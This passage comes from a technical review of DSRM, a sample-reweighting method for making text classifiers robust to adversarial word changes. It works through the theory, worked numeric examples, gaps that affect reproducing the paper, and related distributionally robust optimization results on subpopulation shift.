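The distribution $P_t$ is now just a list of $n$ weights, one for each training sample. It can weight some samples more than others, but it can't put any probability on an input outside the training set. $P_f$ lies almost entirely on such inputs, because $f$ moves every sample unless its loss is already at its highest, and a moved sample will rarely land exactly on another. The inequality $\rho\le\rho_{DS}$ no longer follows, because its proof relied on $P_f$ being one of the candidate distributions.

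In the example it fails. If the first point has weight $a$ and the second has weight $1-a$, the estimate is

$$0.127\,a+0.127\,(1-a)=0.127$$

whatever the value of $a$. This is the clean loss, less than half of the true adversarial loss of 0.313. A larger $\varepsilon$ doesn't help, because it only allows more extreme weights.

The estimate can also exceed the true adversarial loss, so it isn't a lower bound. Suppose we move the second point to $x=1$ and keep its label of $-1$, so the model misclassifies it. Its loss is $\ln(1+e)=1.313$, and an estimate that puts all the weight on it is also 1.313. An attacker with a budget of 1 would raise the two losses to 0.313 and 2.127, which average 1.220, below the estimate. The estimate can therefore err in either direction, whereas PGD always errs on the low side and a verifier on the high side.

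Sinha and colleagues had already pointed out this limit on reweighting in 2017. *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity* (Ho-Nguyen and Wright, 2021) uses the Wasserstein distance because its neighbourhood includes changes to the data points themselves. DSRM restricts the weights to the training set, so it loses the property that connected this distance to adversarial training.

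### Treating all samples as equally distant

Gao and colleagues make a second simplification "for experimental convenience" by using a metric in which any two different data points are the same distance apart. Kuhn and colleagues prove that if this distance is 1, the Wasserstein distance for $p=1$ equals the total variation distance, which is the share of probability that has to move, regardless of how far it goes.

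The lemma no longer holds after this change, even if altered inputs are allowed again. Suppose $\varepsilon=0.1$ in the original example. The worst versions of the two inputs are then 1.9 and $-1.9$, close to where they started. But all of the probability has left its old positions, so the total variation distance is 1, ten times the budget. The proof bounded the shift by how far each input moves, and total variation distance doesn't depend on how far that is. Now $\varepsilon$ limits how unequal the weights may be, and it has no fixed relation to how much an attacker may change a sentence.

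The new metric also ignores which samples resemble each other. Rui Gao and Kleywegt (2016) give an example with photographs in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*. They summarized each picture by how many of its pixels had each of 256 shades of grey, then compared a washed-out picture with the true one and with one too dark to make out. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common measure that compares probabilities shade by shade, put the true picture further away (5.05) than the dark one (2.33). Any neighbourhood of the washed-out picture large enough to include the true one therefore also included the dark one. The Wasserstein distance put the true picture closer (30.7) than the dark one (84.0), because it accounts for the similarity between neighbouring shades.

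For text, the equal metric counts moving probability from one film review to an unrelated one the same as moving it to a near-copy with a single word changed, even though an attacker can make only the second kind of change.

It also discards the rule about labels. When every pair of samples is equally distant, including pairs with different labels, weight can move from positive reviews to negative ones. If a model does badly on negative reviews, its "worst" distribution will then contain an unusually large share of them. That shift may be worth preparing for, but a word-swapping attack doesn't produce it, because the attack leaves the number of negative reviews unchanged. Sinha and colleagues assign an infinite transport cost to pairs with different labels, which would let probability move only between samples with the same label. Under that rule, no reweighting would be possible in the two-point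 example.

Total variation is a φ-divergence, one of a family of measures that compare two distributions by the ratio of their probabilities at each point. Ho-Nguyen and Wright remark that neighbourhoods built from these measures seem to have no strong theoretical connection to ordinary adversarial training. The practical version of DSRM uses a neighbourhood of this kind, although its derivation starts from one that does have such a connection.

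The weights also depart from the theory because they need not sum to one. The formula that Gao and colleagues derive adds to each sample's equal share an amount proportional to its loss, scaled by $\varepsilon$. With Euclidean length as the scale, each of the two points gets a weight of $0.5+0.707=1.207$, and the weighted loss is 0.306. This is close to the true 0.313 only by coincidence, since the whole increase comes from the extra total weight. If the training set contained 100 copies of each point, the model and its adversarial loss would be the same, but the formula would give 1.92.

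### What an estimate can do without a bound

The best defence of DSRM is that training doesn't need an upper bound on the adversarial loss, or even an accurate estimate of it. It only needs an estimate that falls when the adversarial loss falls. In the two-point example, the reweighted estimate is too low, but doubling $w$ to 2 lowers both the estimate (from 0.127 to 0.018) and the adversarial loss (from 0.313 to 0.127). Adversarial training with PGD also lacks an upper bound, and it works well in practice.

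For a linear classifier, weighting by loss in particular might also help because the correctly classified samples with the highest losses are the ones nearest the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes. A small alteration can flip these samples most easily, and giving them more weight in training may move the boundary away from them. Gao and colleagues make a related point when they attribute DSRM's more even losses on test data to the extra weight it gives to high-loss samples.

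However, a clean sample's loss can be low even when the model is very fragile. For example, the two inputs could each have a second coordinate, making them $(2,\,0.2)$ and $(-2,\,-0.2)$. One classifier uses only the first coordinate, with a weight of 1. Another uses only the second, with a weight of 10. Both have a loss of 0.127 on both samples, so their losses are equal under every reweighting. But if an attacker can change a coordinate by 1, the first classifier's loss rises to 0.313 and the second's to 8.000.

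The two classifiers differ in how steeply their losses rise around each sample. Mehrabi and colleagues quote a theorem showing that, for small budgets, the gap between the Wasserstein worst-case loss and the clean loss is about $\varepsilon$ times a measure of this steepness. For an ordinary attack, the measure is the average slope of the loss at the data points, which is 0.119 for the first classifier and 1.19 for the second. This slope can also be computed from clean data, and gradient penalties use it, but sample weights contain no information about it.

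Reweighting therefore helps only if high loss and fragility go together in real text models, which only experiments can determine. To support the approximation, Gao and colleagues report that it performs well in practice, and they take DSRM's larger gains on IMDB and AG News as a sign that it estimates the inner maximum better. But accuracy under attack measures how robust the trained model is, and a model can become more robust for reasons unrelated to the quality of the estimate. A direct test would strongly attack each of a range of trained models and check whether the clean-data estimate ranks them in the same order as the attack does.

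## How DSRM computes sample weights

The DSRM paper contains two rules for weighting samples. The formula derived from the theory gives more weight to samples with higher losses. The training algorithm gives more weight to samples that would make the model worse on held-out data if it trained on them. Gao and colleagues present the algorithm as a practical version of the theory, but in the same batch, the samples one rule weights most can be the ones the other weights least.

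### The closed-form rule

Take a batch of $n$ training samples with losses $\ell_1,\dots,\ell_n$ and weights $P_1,\dots,P_n$. The weighted loss is $\sum_i P_i\,\ell_i$. Raising $P_i$ slightly raises this sum by $\ell_i$ times as much, so the gradient with respect to the weights is just the list of losses. Gao and colleagues get there through a first-order Taylor expansion, which replaces a curve with a straight line. The weighted loss is already linear in the weights, so the expansion introduces no error. They then start from equal weights and move a distance $\varepsilon$ along the gradient (equation 8 in the paper):

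$$P_i^*=\frac1n+\varepsilon\,\frac{\ell_i}{\|\ell\|}$$

The paper doesn't specify the norm $\|\ell\|$. The natural reading is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squared losses.

Suppose a batch has losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 2.0, and $\varepsilon=0.2$. The Euclidean norm of the loss vector is $\sqrt{4.06}=2.015$. The last sample's weight increases by $0.2\times2.0/2.015=0.199$, and the first sample's weight increases by only 0.010. The table compares the resulting weights with two alternatives whose weights sum to one.

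| Loss | Equal weights | Closed-form rule | Euclidean distance, total fixed at 1 | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 2.0 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Total weight | 1.00 | 1.24 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Weighted loss | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.98 |

The closed-form rule adds weight to even the easiest samples, so the total exceeds one. Subtracting the mean loss from each loss before scaling would keep the total at one, and the three easy samples would then lose weight to the hard one. The last column shows an exact worst case for total variation distance, the measure that follows from treating all samples as equally distant. It moves 0.2 of the probability from the two easiest samples to the hardest. The closed-form rule favours the same sample, but it doesn't exactly solve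 the problem that Gao and colleagues set.

About half of the rise from 0.60 to 1.00 comes from the extra total weight, since dividing the weighted loss by 1.24 leaves 0.81. The extra weight also enlarges the training step, by 24% if all four samples push the parameters the same way and the optimizer is plain gradient descent. Adam, the usual optimizer for BERT, rescales its steps by the recent size of the gradients, so it would cancel most of a constant enlargement but not changes in it from batch to batch.

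The total weight ranges from $1+\varepsilon$, when a single sample accounts for all the loss, to $1+\varepsilon\sqrt n$, when all the losses are equal. Oddly, this makes it highest when there is nothing to reweight. In a batch of 16 with $\varepsilon=1$, it ranges from 2 to 5. With the same $\varepsilon$, the weighted loss in the four-sample example would be 2.61, although no true average of those four losses could exceed 2.0.

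Here $n$ is the batch size, although the theory concerns the whole data distribution. Each sample is weighted relative to only the few others in its batch, so a moderately hard review gets a larger share of the extra weight in an easy batch than in a hard one.

The closed-form rule would cost almost nothing to use. The weighted loss equals the batch mean plus $\varepsilon\|\ell\|$, and differentiating this with respect to the model's parameters gives

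$$\sum_{i=1}^n\Big(\frac1n+\varepsilon\frac{\ell_i}{\|\ell\|}\Big)\nabla_\theta\,\ell_i .$$

These are the weights from the formula, treated as constants. Each update takes one forward pass to get the losses, a line of arithmetic to get the weights, and one backward pass. Gao and colleagues say that their gradient may need second-order differentiation (the gradient of a gradient). Their algorithm does need it because it computes something different from this formula, which doesn't need it because the terms for how the weights change with $\theta$ cancel exactly.

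### The training algorithm

Gao and colleagues begin by copying the pretrained model. They call the copy the virtual model. For each batch, Algorithm 1 in their paper then goes as follows:

1. Set the weight of every training sample in the batch to 1.
2. Compute the gradient of the weighted training loss on the virtual model, and use it to take one ordinary training step on that model.
3. Draw a second batch of clean samples from a held-out set, and compute the virtual model's loss on it.
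4. Differentiate this held-out loss with respect to the training weights from step 1. Call the result $g$.
5. Add $\eta g$ to the weights, where $\eta$ is a step size. This moves the weights in the direction that would raise the held-out loss.
6. Return to the real model and update it on the same training batch with the new weights.

In step 4, the held-out loss depends on the training weights only indirectly. The weights affect the virtual update, which changes the virtual model and therefore its loss on any data. To trace this dependence backwards, a program has to differentiate through a training step, but PyTorch's standard optimizers overwrite the old parameters and leave no record of the step. *Generalized Inner Loop Meta-Learning* (Grefenstette, Amos and colleagues, 2019) describes a software library called `higher` that keeps this record, and Gao and colleagues used it for DSRM.

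The chain rule shows which samples gain weight, something the DSRM paper doesn't work out. Let $V$ be the average held-out loss, $\theta^\star$ the virtual model's parameters before its update, and $\alpha$ the learning rate. With plain gradient descent, the virtual update is

$$\theta^{\star}_{\text{new}}=\theta^\star-\alpha\sum_i w_i\,\nabla\ell_i(\theta^\star).$$

Raising $w_i$ by a small amount moves the updated parameters by $-\alpha\nabla\ell_i(\theta^\star)$ times that amount. The held-out loss changes by the dot product of this movement with its own gradient:

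$$g_i=\frac{\partial V}{\partial w_i}=-\alpha\,\nabla V(\theta^{\star}_{\text{new}})\cdot\nabla\ell_i(\theta^\star).$$

Step 5 therefore gives sample $i$ a weight of

$$w_i=1-\alpha\eta\,\nabla V(\theta^{\star}_{\text{new}})\cdot\nabla\ell_i(\theta^\star).$$

A sample loses weight if the two gradients point the same way, because training on it also improves performance on the held-out data, and gains weight if they point in opposite directions, because training on it makes that performance worse. The same idea applies with an optimizer such as Adam, but the formula has an extra factor that rescales each parameter's contribution.

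### How the two rules differ

The closed-form rule and the algorithm give different weights even for the one-parameter model from the previous section. The model's parameter is 1, and the batch contains a correctly classified sample ($x=2$, label $+1$, loss 0.127) and a misclassified one ($x=1$, label $-1$, loss 1.313). Training on the first sample raises the parameter because its gradient is $-0.238$, while training on the second lowers it because its gradient is $0.731$. The table gives each sample's new weight as a multiple of its starting weight, using $\varepsilon=0.2$ for the closed-form rule and $\alpha=0.1$ and $\eta=10$ for the algorithm.

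| Rule | Correctly classified sample | Misclassified sample |
|---|---|---|
| Closed form | 1.04 | 1.40 |
| Algorithm, held-out sample is a copy of the misclassified one | 1.17 | 0.47 |
| Algorithm, held-out sample is a copy of the correctly classified one | 0.94 | 1.19 |

The closed-form rule gives the misclassified sample more weight in every case because it uses only the losses in the batch. The algorithm does so only when learning that sample would not help with the held-out data. When the held-out sample is a copy of the misclassified one, the algorithm cuts the misclassified sample's weight by more than half.

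The closed-form rule and the algorithm also disagree on sarcastic film reviews when such reviews are common. The held-out batch will then include some, and learning from a sarcastic training review will help to classify them, so the algorithm lowers that review's weight. The closed-form rule raises it because the review has a high loss. A mislabeled review also has a high loss, and training on it tends to hurt held-out performance, so both rules raise its weight.

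The loss still affects the algorithm's weights, but indirectly. Cross-entropy has only a small gradient when the model gives the correct label a probability near 1, so easy samples keep weights close to 1. The weights of hard samples can move far from 1 in either direction.

The two rules define the worst weights differently. In the theory, the weights describe a population that the model might face, and the worst weights are those that maximize its current loss. In the algorithm, the weights describe a training step that the model might take, and the worst are those that would make it perform worst on other data. Gao and colleagues credit DSRM's more even test losses to the extra weight on high-loss samples, but this extra weight is a feature of the theory's formula much more than of the algorithm.

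It is also less obvious why the algorithm should help. Suppose the virtual and real models have the same parameters and the steps are small. Let $a_i$ be the dot product of the held-out gradient with sample $i$'s gradient. An ordinary step changes the held-out loss by about $-\alpha\sum_i a_i$. The new weights add a nonnegative term, $\alpha^2\eta\sum_i a_i^2$, so the reweighted step lowers the held-out loss by less than an ordinary step would, or raises it by more. In the example with a copy of the misclassified sample, the change to the parameter shrinks by 87%.

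Restraining training in this way might still improve robustness by keeping the model from fitting clean data too confidently. Flooding-X works on a related principle. If DSRM works this way, its robustness gains are weak evidence that it estimates the adversarial loss.

### The same gradient with the opposite sign

The algorithm's look-ahead resembles an earlier method for training on bad labels, from *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2018). That method also takes a trial step, measures the loss on clean held-out samples and differentiates it with respect to the training weights. It then adjusts the weights in the direction that lowers the held-out loss, so helpful samples gain weight. Gao and colleagues don't cite this work.

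Ren and colleagues start the weights at zero, so their trial step leaves the model where it was and both gradients belong to the same parameters. After one step on the weights, they replace any negative weight with zero and divide by the total:

$$w_i=\frac{\max(0,\;\nabla V\cdot\nabla\ell_i)}{\sum_j\max(0,\;\nabla V\cdot\nabla\ell_j)}$$

If every weight is zero, Ren and colleagues leave them all at zero. DSRM's algorithm includes neither a lower limit nor a division by the total, so the problems that each prevents could arise in DSRM. The lower limit rules out negative weights, which would train the model to get some samples wrong. Ren and colleagues say this usually makes training unstable. Dividing by the total keeps the training step at its normal size and makes the step size $\eta$ cancel out. *Revisiting Meta-Learning with Noisy Labels* (2025) describes a version of the same look-ahead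 that keeps every weight between 0 and 1.

Without that division, the sample weights depend heavily on the size of $\eta$. The gradient $g$ is proportional to the learning rate, which for BERT is typically around 0.00002. With $\eta=1$ and plain gradient descent, the dot product of the two gradients would have to be about 5,000 to change a sample weight by 0.1. Gao and colleagues don't report a value for $\eta$.

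Ren and colleagues also expand the dot product for a simple network to show more concretely what it measures. Each layer contributes the similarity between the training and held-out inputs to that layer, multiplied by the similarity between the error signals passed back to it. A training sentence therefore scores highly if the network represents it much as it represents the held-out sentences and the error signals are also similar. Ren's method would give that sentence more weight, whereas DSRM would give it less.

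Reversing the sign is risky when some training labels are wrong. Ren and colleagues changed some CIFAR labels to a single "background" class, and their rule gave most of the mislabelled images a weight of zero. A zero weight means the sample's gradient opposes the held-out gradient or is unrelated to it. DSRM would raise the weights of the opposing samples, so it should learn the errors faster on badly labelled data. Ren and colleagues also prove that their rule never raises the total held-out loss if the learning rate is small enough and certain smoothness conditions hold. This guarantee does not carry over to a rule with the opposite sign.

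In *Towards Adversarially Robust Text Classifiers by Learning to Reweight Clean Examples* (2022), Xu, Zhang and colleagues had already used Ren's rule to make text classifiers more robust. They also used the `higher` library and held out a tenth of the training data, but they usually added adversarial sentences to the held-out set. When they used only clean held-out sentences, the model still became more robust, which surprised them. They suggest that reweighting kept it from overfitting the training set.

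Using only clean data, Xu and colleagues favoured the helpful samples, while Gao and colleagues, going by their algorithm, favoured the harmful ones, yet both reported better robustness. DSRM's explanation does not easily account for this. Perhaps which samples are favoured matters less than the disturbance the weighting causes.

Gao and colleagues didn't compare DSRM with random weights, so it's hard to know how much its choice of weights contributes. Ren and colleagues made that comparison for their own weighting rule on CIFAR-10, after changing 40% of the labels at random. Ordinary training reached 68.0% accuracy, random weights reached 86.1%, and their rule, which used 1,000 correctly labelled images, reached 86.9%. When the wrong labels all belonged to one class, random weights reached only 69.5%, against 86.7% for the rule. These experiments concerned mislabelled images, so they don't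 show how random weights would perform on text under attack.

The look-ahead also takes extra computation. Ren and colleagues estimate that their method takes about three times as much as ordinary training, because it needs a forward and backward pass on each of the two batches, another backward pass through the first gradient, and a final backward pass for the real update. DSRM needs the same kinds of passes.

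### Details needed to repeat the work

The algorithm and the rest of the DSRM paper disagree on several settings.

| Setting | Algorithm | Text and appendices |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weight of each sample | 1 | $1/n$ |
| Held-out batch | Twice the training batch | 64 sentences, or 32 for IMDB |
| Size of the change to the weights | Step size $\eta$, with no value given | Threshold $\varepsilon$ of 0.8, 1, 1.2 or 1.5 |
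| Starting point of the trial step | A separate model, copied once | Apparently the current parameters |

Gao and colleagues trained on batches of 16 sentences of up to 128 tokens (words or pieces of words), except for IMDB, where they used batches of 8 reviews of up to 256 tokens. The held-out batches were four times as large as the training batches. They held out 10% of the training set, or about 2,500 reviews for IMDB and about 12,000 items for AG News. One appendix implies that they did this for every dataset, while another mentions only IMDB and AG News.

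The starting weight matters because the algorithm adds $\eta g$ to it. In a batch of 16, the same addition is 16 times as large relative to a starting weight of $1/16$ as it is to a starting weight of 1.

The thresholds are harder to interpret. Total variation distance can't exceed 1, so thresholds of 1, 1.2 and 1.5 would permit any reweighting if they limited the shift of the distribution. Gao and colleagues write in an appendix that they raised the mean loss "to a fixed threshold" and truncated the weights when the adversarial loss went above it. On that reading, $\varepsilon$ is an upper limit on the loss, and a high one for the two-class datasets SST-2, IMDB and QNLI (pairs of questions and sentences), because a model that gave both classes equal probability would have a loss of only 0.69. The appendix doesn't specify whether truncating means shrinking the last step, cutting off the largest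 weights or something else. It also doesn't specify which threshold went with which dataset.

The most serious question concerns the virtual model, which the algorithm copies from the real model only once, before the first batch. Because the sample weights return to 1 at the start of every batch, the virtual model goes through ordinary training alongside the real one. The sample weights for the real model then depend on the gradients of an undefended model that drifts further from it with every step.

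This would also weaken the reweighting as training continues. Gao and colleagues report that ordinary training overfits SST-2 and IMDB after one pass over the data, and they trained for eight passes. Once the virtual model fits nearly every training sample, its training gradients are close to zero, and so is $g$. The weights would then stay near 1, and the real model would get ordinary training too.

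The line that resets the virtual model may just be missing. Grefenstette and colleagues' general procedure for the `higher` library copies the current model before each trial update, and Ren and colleagues also start each trial step from the current parameters. The DSRM paper's text describes updating the parameters for one step and then "re-updating" them, which suggests the same thing. Gao and colleagues say their code is public, so anyone repeating the work should check there whether the virtual model resets, what value $\eta$ takes, and how the truncation works.

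## What worst-case reweighting can protect against

Even an exact solution to the reweighting problem would mainly protect a model against a change in the mix of its data, such as a test set with far more negative reviews than the training set. It would not generally protect against altered inputs. Two theoretical results also suggest that reweighting may have little effect on large classifiers, although it clearly helps on some datasets where one kind of sample is rare.

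### Two exact solutions

Machine-learning papers usually call φ-divergences, such as total variation distance, "f-divergences". Take $n$ samples with losses $\ell_1,\dots,\ell_n$ and equal weights of $1/n$, and imagine an adversary who multiplies each weight by a factor $r_i$ to make the average loss as high as possible. For a convex function $f$ with $f(1)=0$, the adversary solves

$$\max_{r}\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n r_i\,\ell_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad r_i\ge 0,\quad \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n r_i=1,\quad \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n f(r_i)\le\kappa.$$

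The first two conditions require the weights to be nonnegative and sum to one. The third keeps the reweighted data within an f-divergence radius $\kappa$ of the original data. Choosing $f(r)=|r-1|/2$ gives total variation distance, and $f(r)=r\ln r$ gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence.

The KL problem has a neat solution. At the optimum, the benefit of raising $r_i$ slightly, which is $\ell_i$, must balance the cost in divergence. This means that $\ell_i=\tau(\ln r_i+1)$ plus a constant, and solving for $r_i$ gives

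$$r_i=\frac{\exp(\ell_i/\tau)}{\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n\exp(\ell_j/\tau)}.$$

The weights therefore grow exponentially with the loss. The radius determines $\tau$, often called the temperature. A smaller $\tau$ means more extreme weights and a larger $\kappa$. In *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018) find $\tau$ by binary search, which adds almost no computation.

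Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of the samples. Here the adversary may multiply any weight by at most $1/\alpha$, so it raises the weights of the highest-loss samples to that limit and sets the rest to zero. The table applies both rules to the four losses from the previous section.

| Loss | Equal weights | KL, τ = 1 | CVaR, α = 0.5 | CVaR, α = 0.25 |
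|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.102 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.102 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.113 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2.0 | 0.25 | 0.683 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Weighted loss | 0.60 | 1.41 | 1.10 | 2.00 |

The KL column corresponds to a radius of 0.41. Doubling $\tau$ to 2 shrinks the radius to 0.10 and the hardest sample's weight to 0.46.

Neither rule uses anything about a sample except its loss.

### Worst-case error and ordinary error

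Hu and colleagues prove that this freedom to pick out individual samples defeats the purpose of the method when the loss just counts errors (the "0-1 loss"). The adversary's best option is then to move weight from correctly classified samples to misclassified ones. The damage depends on how many samples the model gets wrong, not which ones. Two models with ordinary error rates of 10% and 20% have the following worst-case error rates.

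| Allowed reweighting | Model with 10% errors | Model with 20% errors |
|---|---|---|
| CVaR, α = 0.5 | 20% | 40% |
| KL, radius 0.5 | 50% | 66% |
| Total variation, radius 0.2 | 30% | 40% |

Worst-case reweighting changes the models' error values without changing their ranking. The theorem of Hu and colleagues covers any f-divergence, as long as the worst-case error stays below 100%. (At 100%, the measure no longer distinguishes between models. With CVaR at $\alpha=0.5$, every model that gets at least half the samples wrong has a worst-case error of 100%.) So a model that minimizes the worst-case error also minimizes the ordinary error, and choosing training settings by worst-case validation error gives the same result as choosing them by ordinary validation error.

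The total variation row is the closest to DSRM. If the weights sum to one, the worst-case error is the ordinary error plus the radius, so two models with the same clean accuracy get the same score even if one is far more fragile.

Training, however, uses a smooth substitute for the 0-1 loss, usually cross-entropy, under which the worst-case average and the ordinary average can rank models differently. Hu and colleagues have two results for this case. The first is that, with unlimited data and a model that can represent any function, at least one solution of the worst-case problem makes the same predictions as the best possible classifier for the unshifted data.

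The second result applies to real models with a single output score, including neural networks with two classes. Wherever worst-case training can settle, ordinary training with some steeper loss could settle too. KL reweighting with $\tau$ fixed at 1 is a concrete case. It amounts to minimizing the average of $\exp(\ell_i)$, and for the logistic loss this is

$$\exp\big(\ln(1+e^{-m})\big)=1+e^{-m},$$

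where $m$ is the margin, the score multiplied by the correct label. Apart from the constant, this is the exponential loss used in AdaBoost, a classic method for combining weak classifiers. For a confidently misclassified sample with $m=-5$, the logistic loss has a slope of about 1 and the exponential loss has a slope of about 148. A single mislabelled review can therefore pull on the model about 150 times as hard.

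Hu and colleagues tested linear classifiers on eight datasets with a KL radius of 0.5. Unrestricted reweighting raised the ordinary error on all eight, though sometimes only slightly. It clearly lowered the error under the worst shift in class proportions on only two datasets.

Their remedy is to make the adversary reweight whole groups. The user groups the training samples by class, by subcategory, or by when or where they were collected, and all samples in a group share one weight. Suppose there are two groups of equal size. Model A makes no errors on the first and 20% on the second, while model B makes 12% on each. Model A has the lower ordinary error, 10% against 12%. But if all the weight can move to one group, A's worst-case error is 20% and B's is still 12%. The ranking reverses, so the worst-case measure now adds information beyond the ordinary error. Weighting whole classes lowered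 the error under the worst class shift on seven of the eight datasets. On 20newsgroups, a collection of online posts sorted by topic, that error fell from 44.1% to 40.0%, but the ordinary error rose from 28.9% to 34.7%.

This remedy requires knowing in advance which groups could become more common. For attacks on text, it is hard to say what those groups would be.

### Models that fit every training sample

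The second theoretical result concerns the model that gradient descent finds, rather than the model that minimizes the objective. In *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) consider any method that trains on a weighted average of sample losses, with weights that may change at every step. ("ERM", or empirical risk minimization, is ordinary training on the plain average.) They show that if a model has more parameters than training samples and trains long enough to fit every sample, the weights can stop affecting the result.

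For example, suppose a linear regression model has three parameters that start at zero, and we train it on two samples. The input $(1,0,0)$ has target 1, and the input $(0,1,1)$ has target 2. Every gradient step adds some multiple of each input to the parameters, so they always have the form $(a,b,b)$. Fitting the first sample requires $a=1$, and fitting the second requires $2b=2$, so training must end at $(1,1,1)$. Other parameters, such as $(1,2,0)$, also fit both samples, but training can't reach them from zero. The sample weights affect only how quickly the model fits each sample.

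Classification works a little differently because the logistic loss never reaches zero. The parameters keep growing, but their direction converges. For linear models, Zhai and colleagues show that the direction approaches the maximum-margin classifier, which leaves the widest gap between the decision boundary and the nearest samples. That classifier also doesn't depend on the sample weights.

One test of the regression result used six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one, and a linear model with 784 parameters. Ordinary training, training with fixed example weights that balanced the two classes, and training with example weights that kept shifting towards the worse class all ended at the same parameters.

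Several assumptions limit what this implies for a model like BERT:

- The inputs must be linearly independent, and the learning rate must be small.
- The model must be linear or a very wide, fully connected network. For unregularized networks, the proof covers only regression.
- In the classification results, every sample's weight must stay above some positive level. CVaR breaks this condition because it gives some samples zero weight at every step, and nothing in DSRM's algorithm guarantees it either.
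- Training must continue for a very long time.

Regularization can restore the influence of the example weights, but only if it is strong. Zhai and colleagues added a penalty on how far the parameters move from their starting point. If the reweighted model can still fit the training data almost perfectly, it ends up close to the model trained without reweighting. In the six-image experiment, a penalty of 0.1 made no difference to the final parameters, while a penalty of 10 led the methods to different parameters and kept the training loss above zero.

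Stopping training early also preserves some of the weights' influence, because the model hasn't finished fitting the samples it learns more slowly. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that reweighting with early stopping beats ordinary training on some easy tasks, but cite large benchmarks of realistic shifts where it usually doesn't. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) mentions another remedy, discarding some of the common samples instead of giving the rare ones more weight.

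BERT is neither linear nor extremely wide, and DSRM's eight passes over the data may be too few for the theorem's effect to dominate, so the result is a reason for caution but doesn't prove that DSRM can't work. It suggests that any benefit from reweighting should depend heavily on when training stops. Reweighting also differs from adversarial training in that it leaves the training samples unchanged, and in these theorems those samples and the starting point determine the final model.

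### Subpopulation shift

Reweighting is best suited to subpopulation shift. *ProME* (2026) uses the standard definition, in which the proportions of groups change between training and use while the distribution within each group stays the same. A model can have high average accuracy and still fail on a rare group, so researchers report accuracy on the worst group. If users know the groups, they can reweight them directly, as Hu and colleagues suggest. Finding useful weights is harder without group labels.

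*Modeling the Second Player in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Michel, Hashimoto and Neubig, 2021) uses a language model as the adversary. The language model first learns to assign a probability to each labelled training sentence. It then keeps training alongside the classifier, with extra emphasis on sentences the classifier gets wrong. Each sentence's weight in the classifier's training is its current probability divided by its initial one. Although the language model could generate new sentences, the classifier trains only on real ones, because it would learn nonsense from poorly generated text.

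The intended advantage of using a language model is that it generalizes. It can easily make a whole type of sentence more probable, but it has more trouble singling out one odd sentence. This restricts the adversary somewhat like group labels do, but no one has to supply the groups.

To test this, Michel and colleagues added a misleading clue to SST-2, a dataset of film-review sentences. They put "so ," at the start of 95% of the negative sentences and 5% of the positive ones. A classifier can do well on average by relying on "so", but it will fail on positive sentences that contain it and negative sentences that don't. Their second test used BERT to classify tweets from FDCL18, a dataset of about 100,000 tweets labelled hateful, abusive, spam or normal. They grouped these tweets by both label and variety of English, which another program estimated.

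Michel, Hashimoto and Neubig (2022), in *Distributionally Robust Models with Parametric Likelihood Ratios*, then replaced the language model with an ordinary network that outputs a weight for each sample directly. They divided the weights in each batch by their total and penalized extreme ones. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs. The last row is for training with known groups.

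| Method | SST-2 with clue: worst group | SST-2 with clue: average | FDCL18: worst group | FDCL18: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2.2 | 95.1 | 19.6 | 81.6 |
| CVaR | 24.4 | 89.0 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| KL weights | 28.1 | 92.5 | 17.5 | 81.2 |
| Language model as adversary (2021) | 35.0 | 84.2 | 30.3 | 79.9 |
| Learned weights (2022) | 50.7 | 86.6 | 53.5 | 76.6 |
| Known groups | 67.7 | 77.9 | 55.2 | 72.4 |

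Reweighting can therefore change a large text classifier a great deal, despite the theorems about the limit of long training. KL weights alone raised accuracy on the worst group of the altered SST-2 from 2% to 28%. But they did not improve worst-group accuracy on the tweets, and CVaR lowered both worst-group and average accuracy there. The learned weights gave much higher worst-group accuracy on both datasets, but lower average accuracy.

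On images, the learned weights achieved a smaller share of the gain from training with known groups. On Waterbirds, where most water birds appear in front of water, the learned weights raised worst-group accuracy from 68.3% to 73.5%, while training with known groups reached 85.6%. On a hair-colour task using celebrity photographs, they raised it from 40.3% to 55.8%, compared with 89.2% for training with known groups.

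When to stop training mattered about as much as the weights, as the theory of Zhai and colleagues would suggest. In the 2021 experiments on the altered SST-2, the language-model method scored 0% on the worst validation group when training stopped at the best average validation accuracy, and about 32% when the stopping point was chosen by the worst loss under any of the adversaries saved during training. On the tweets, just using group labels in the validation data to decide when to stop raised ordinary BERT's worst-group accuracy from 19.6% to 34.1%, which is more than the 2021 method achieved without the labels.

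In the 2022 paper, Michel and colleagues also tested why learned weights work better. They gave each SST-2 training sentence a 10% chance of having its label replaced with a random one. Average accuracy fell by around 20 points with weights from exact rules such as KL and CVaR, but by only about 5 with learned weights. The exact rules put too much weight on the mislabelled sentences.

In a small synthetic problem, they then let the adversary take several steps for each step of the classifier, which should bring it closer to the true worst case. Accuracy on the worst group fell, so a better solution to the inner maximization gave a less robust model. This is another reason not to treat DSRM's robustness as evidence of an accurate estimate.

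### What came after learned adversaries

Later work mostly continues to restrict the adversary. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* allows only groups that a simple function of the input can pick out, such as all photographs with a certain background. Randomly mislabelled samples share no such feature, so the adversary can't isolate them. The paper reports that this method performs as well as training with known groups on datasets that have group labels. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) estimates groups by clustering the training data within each class and trains against the worst mixture of them.

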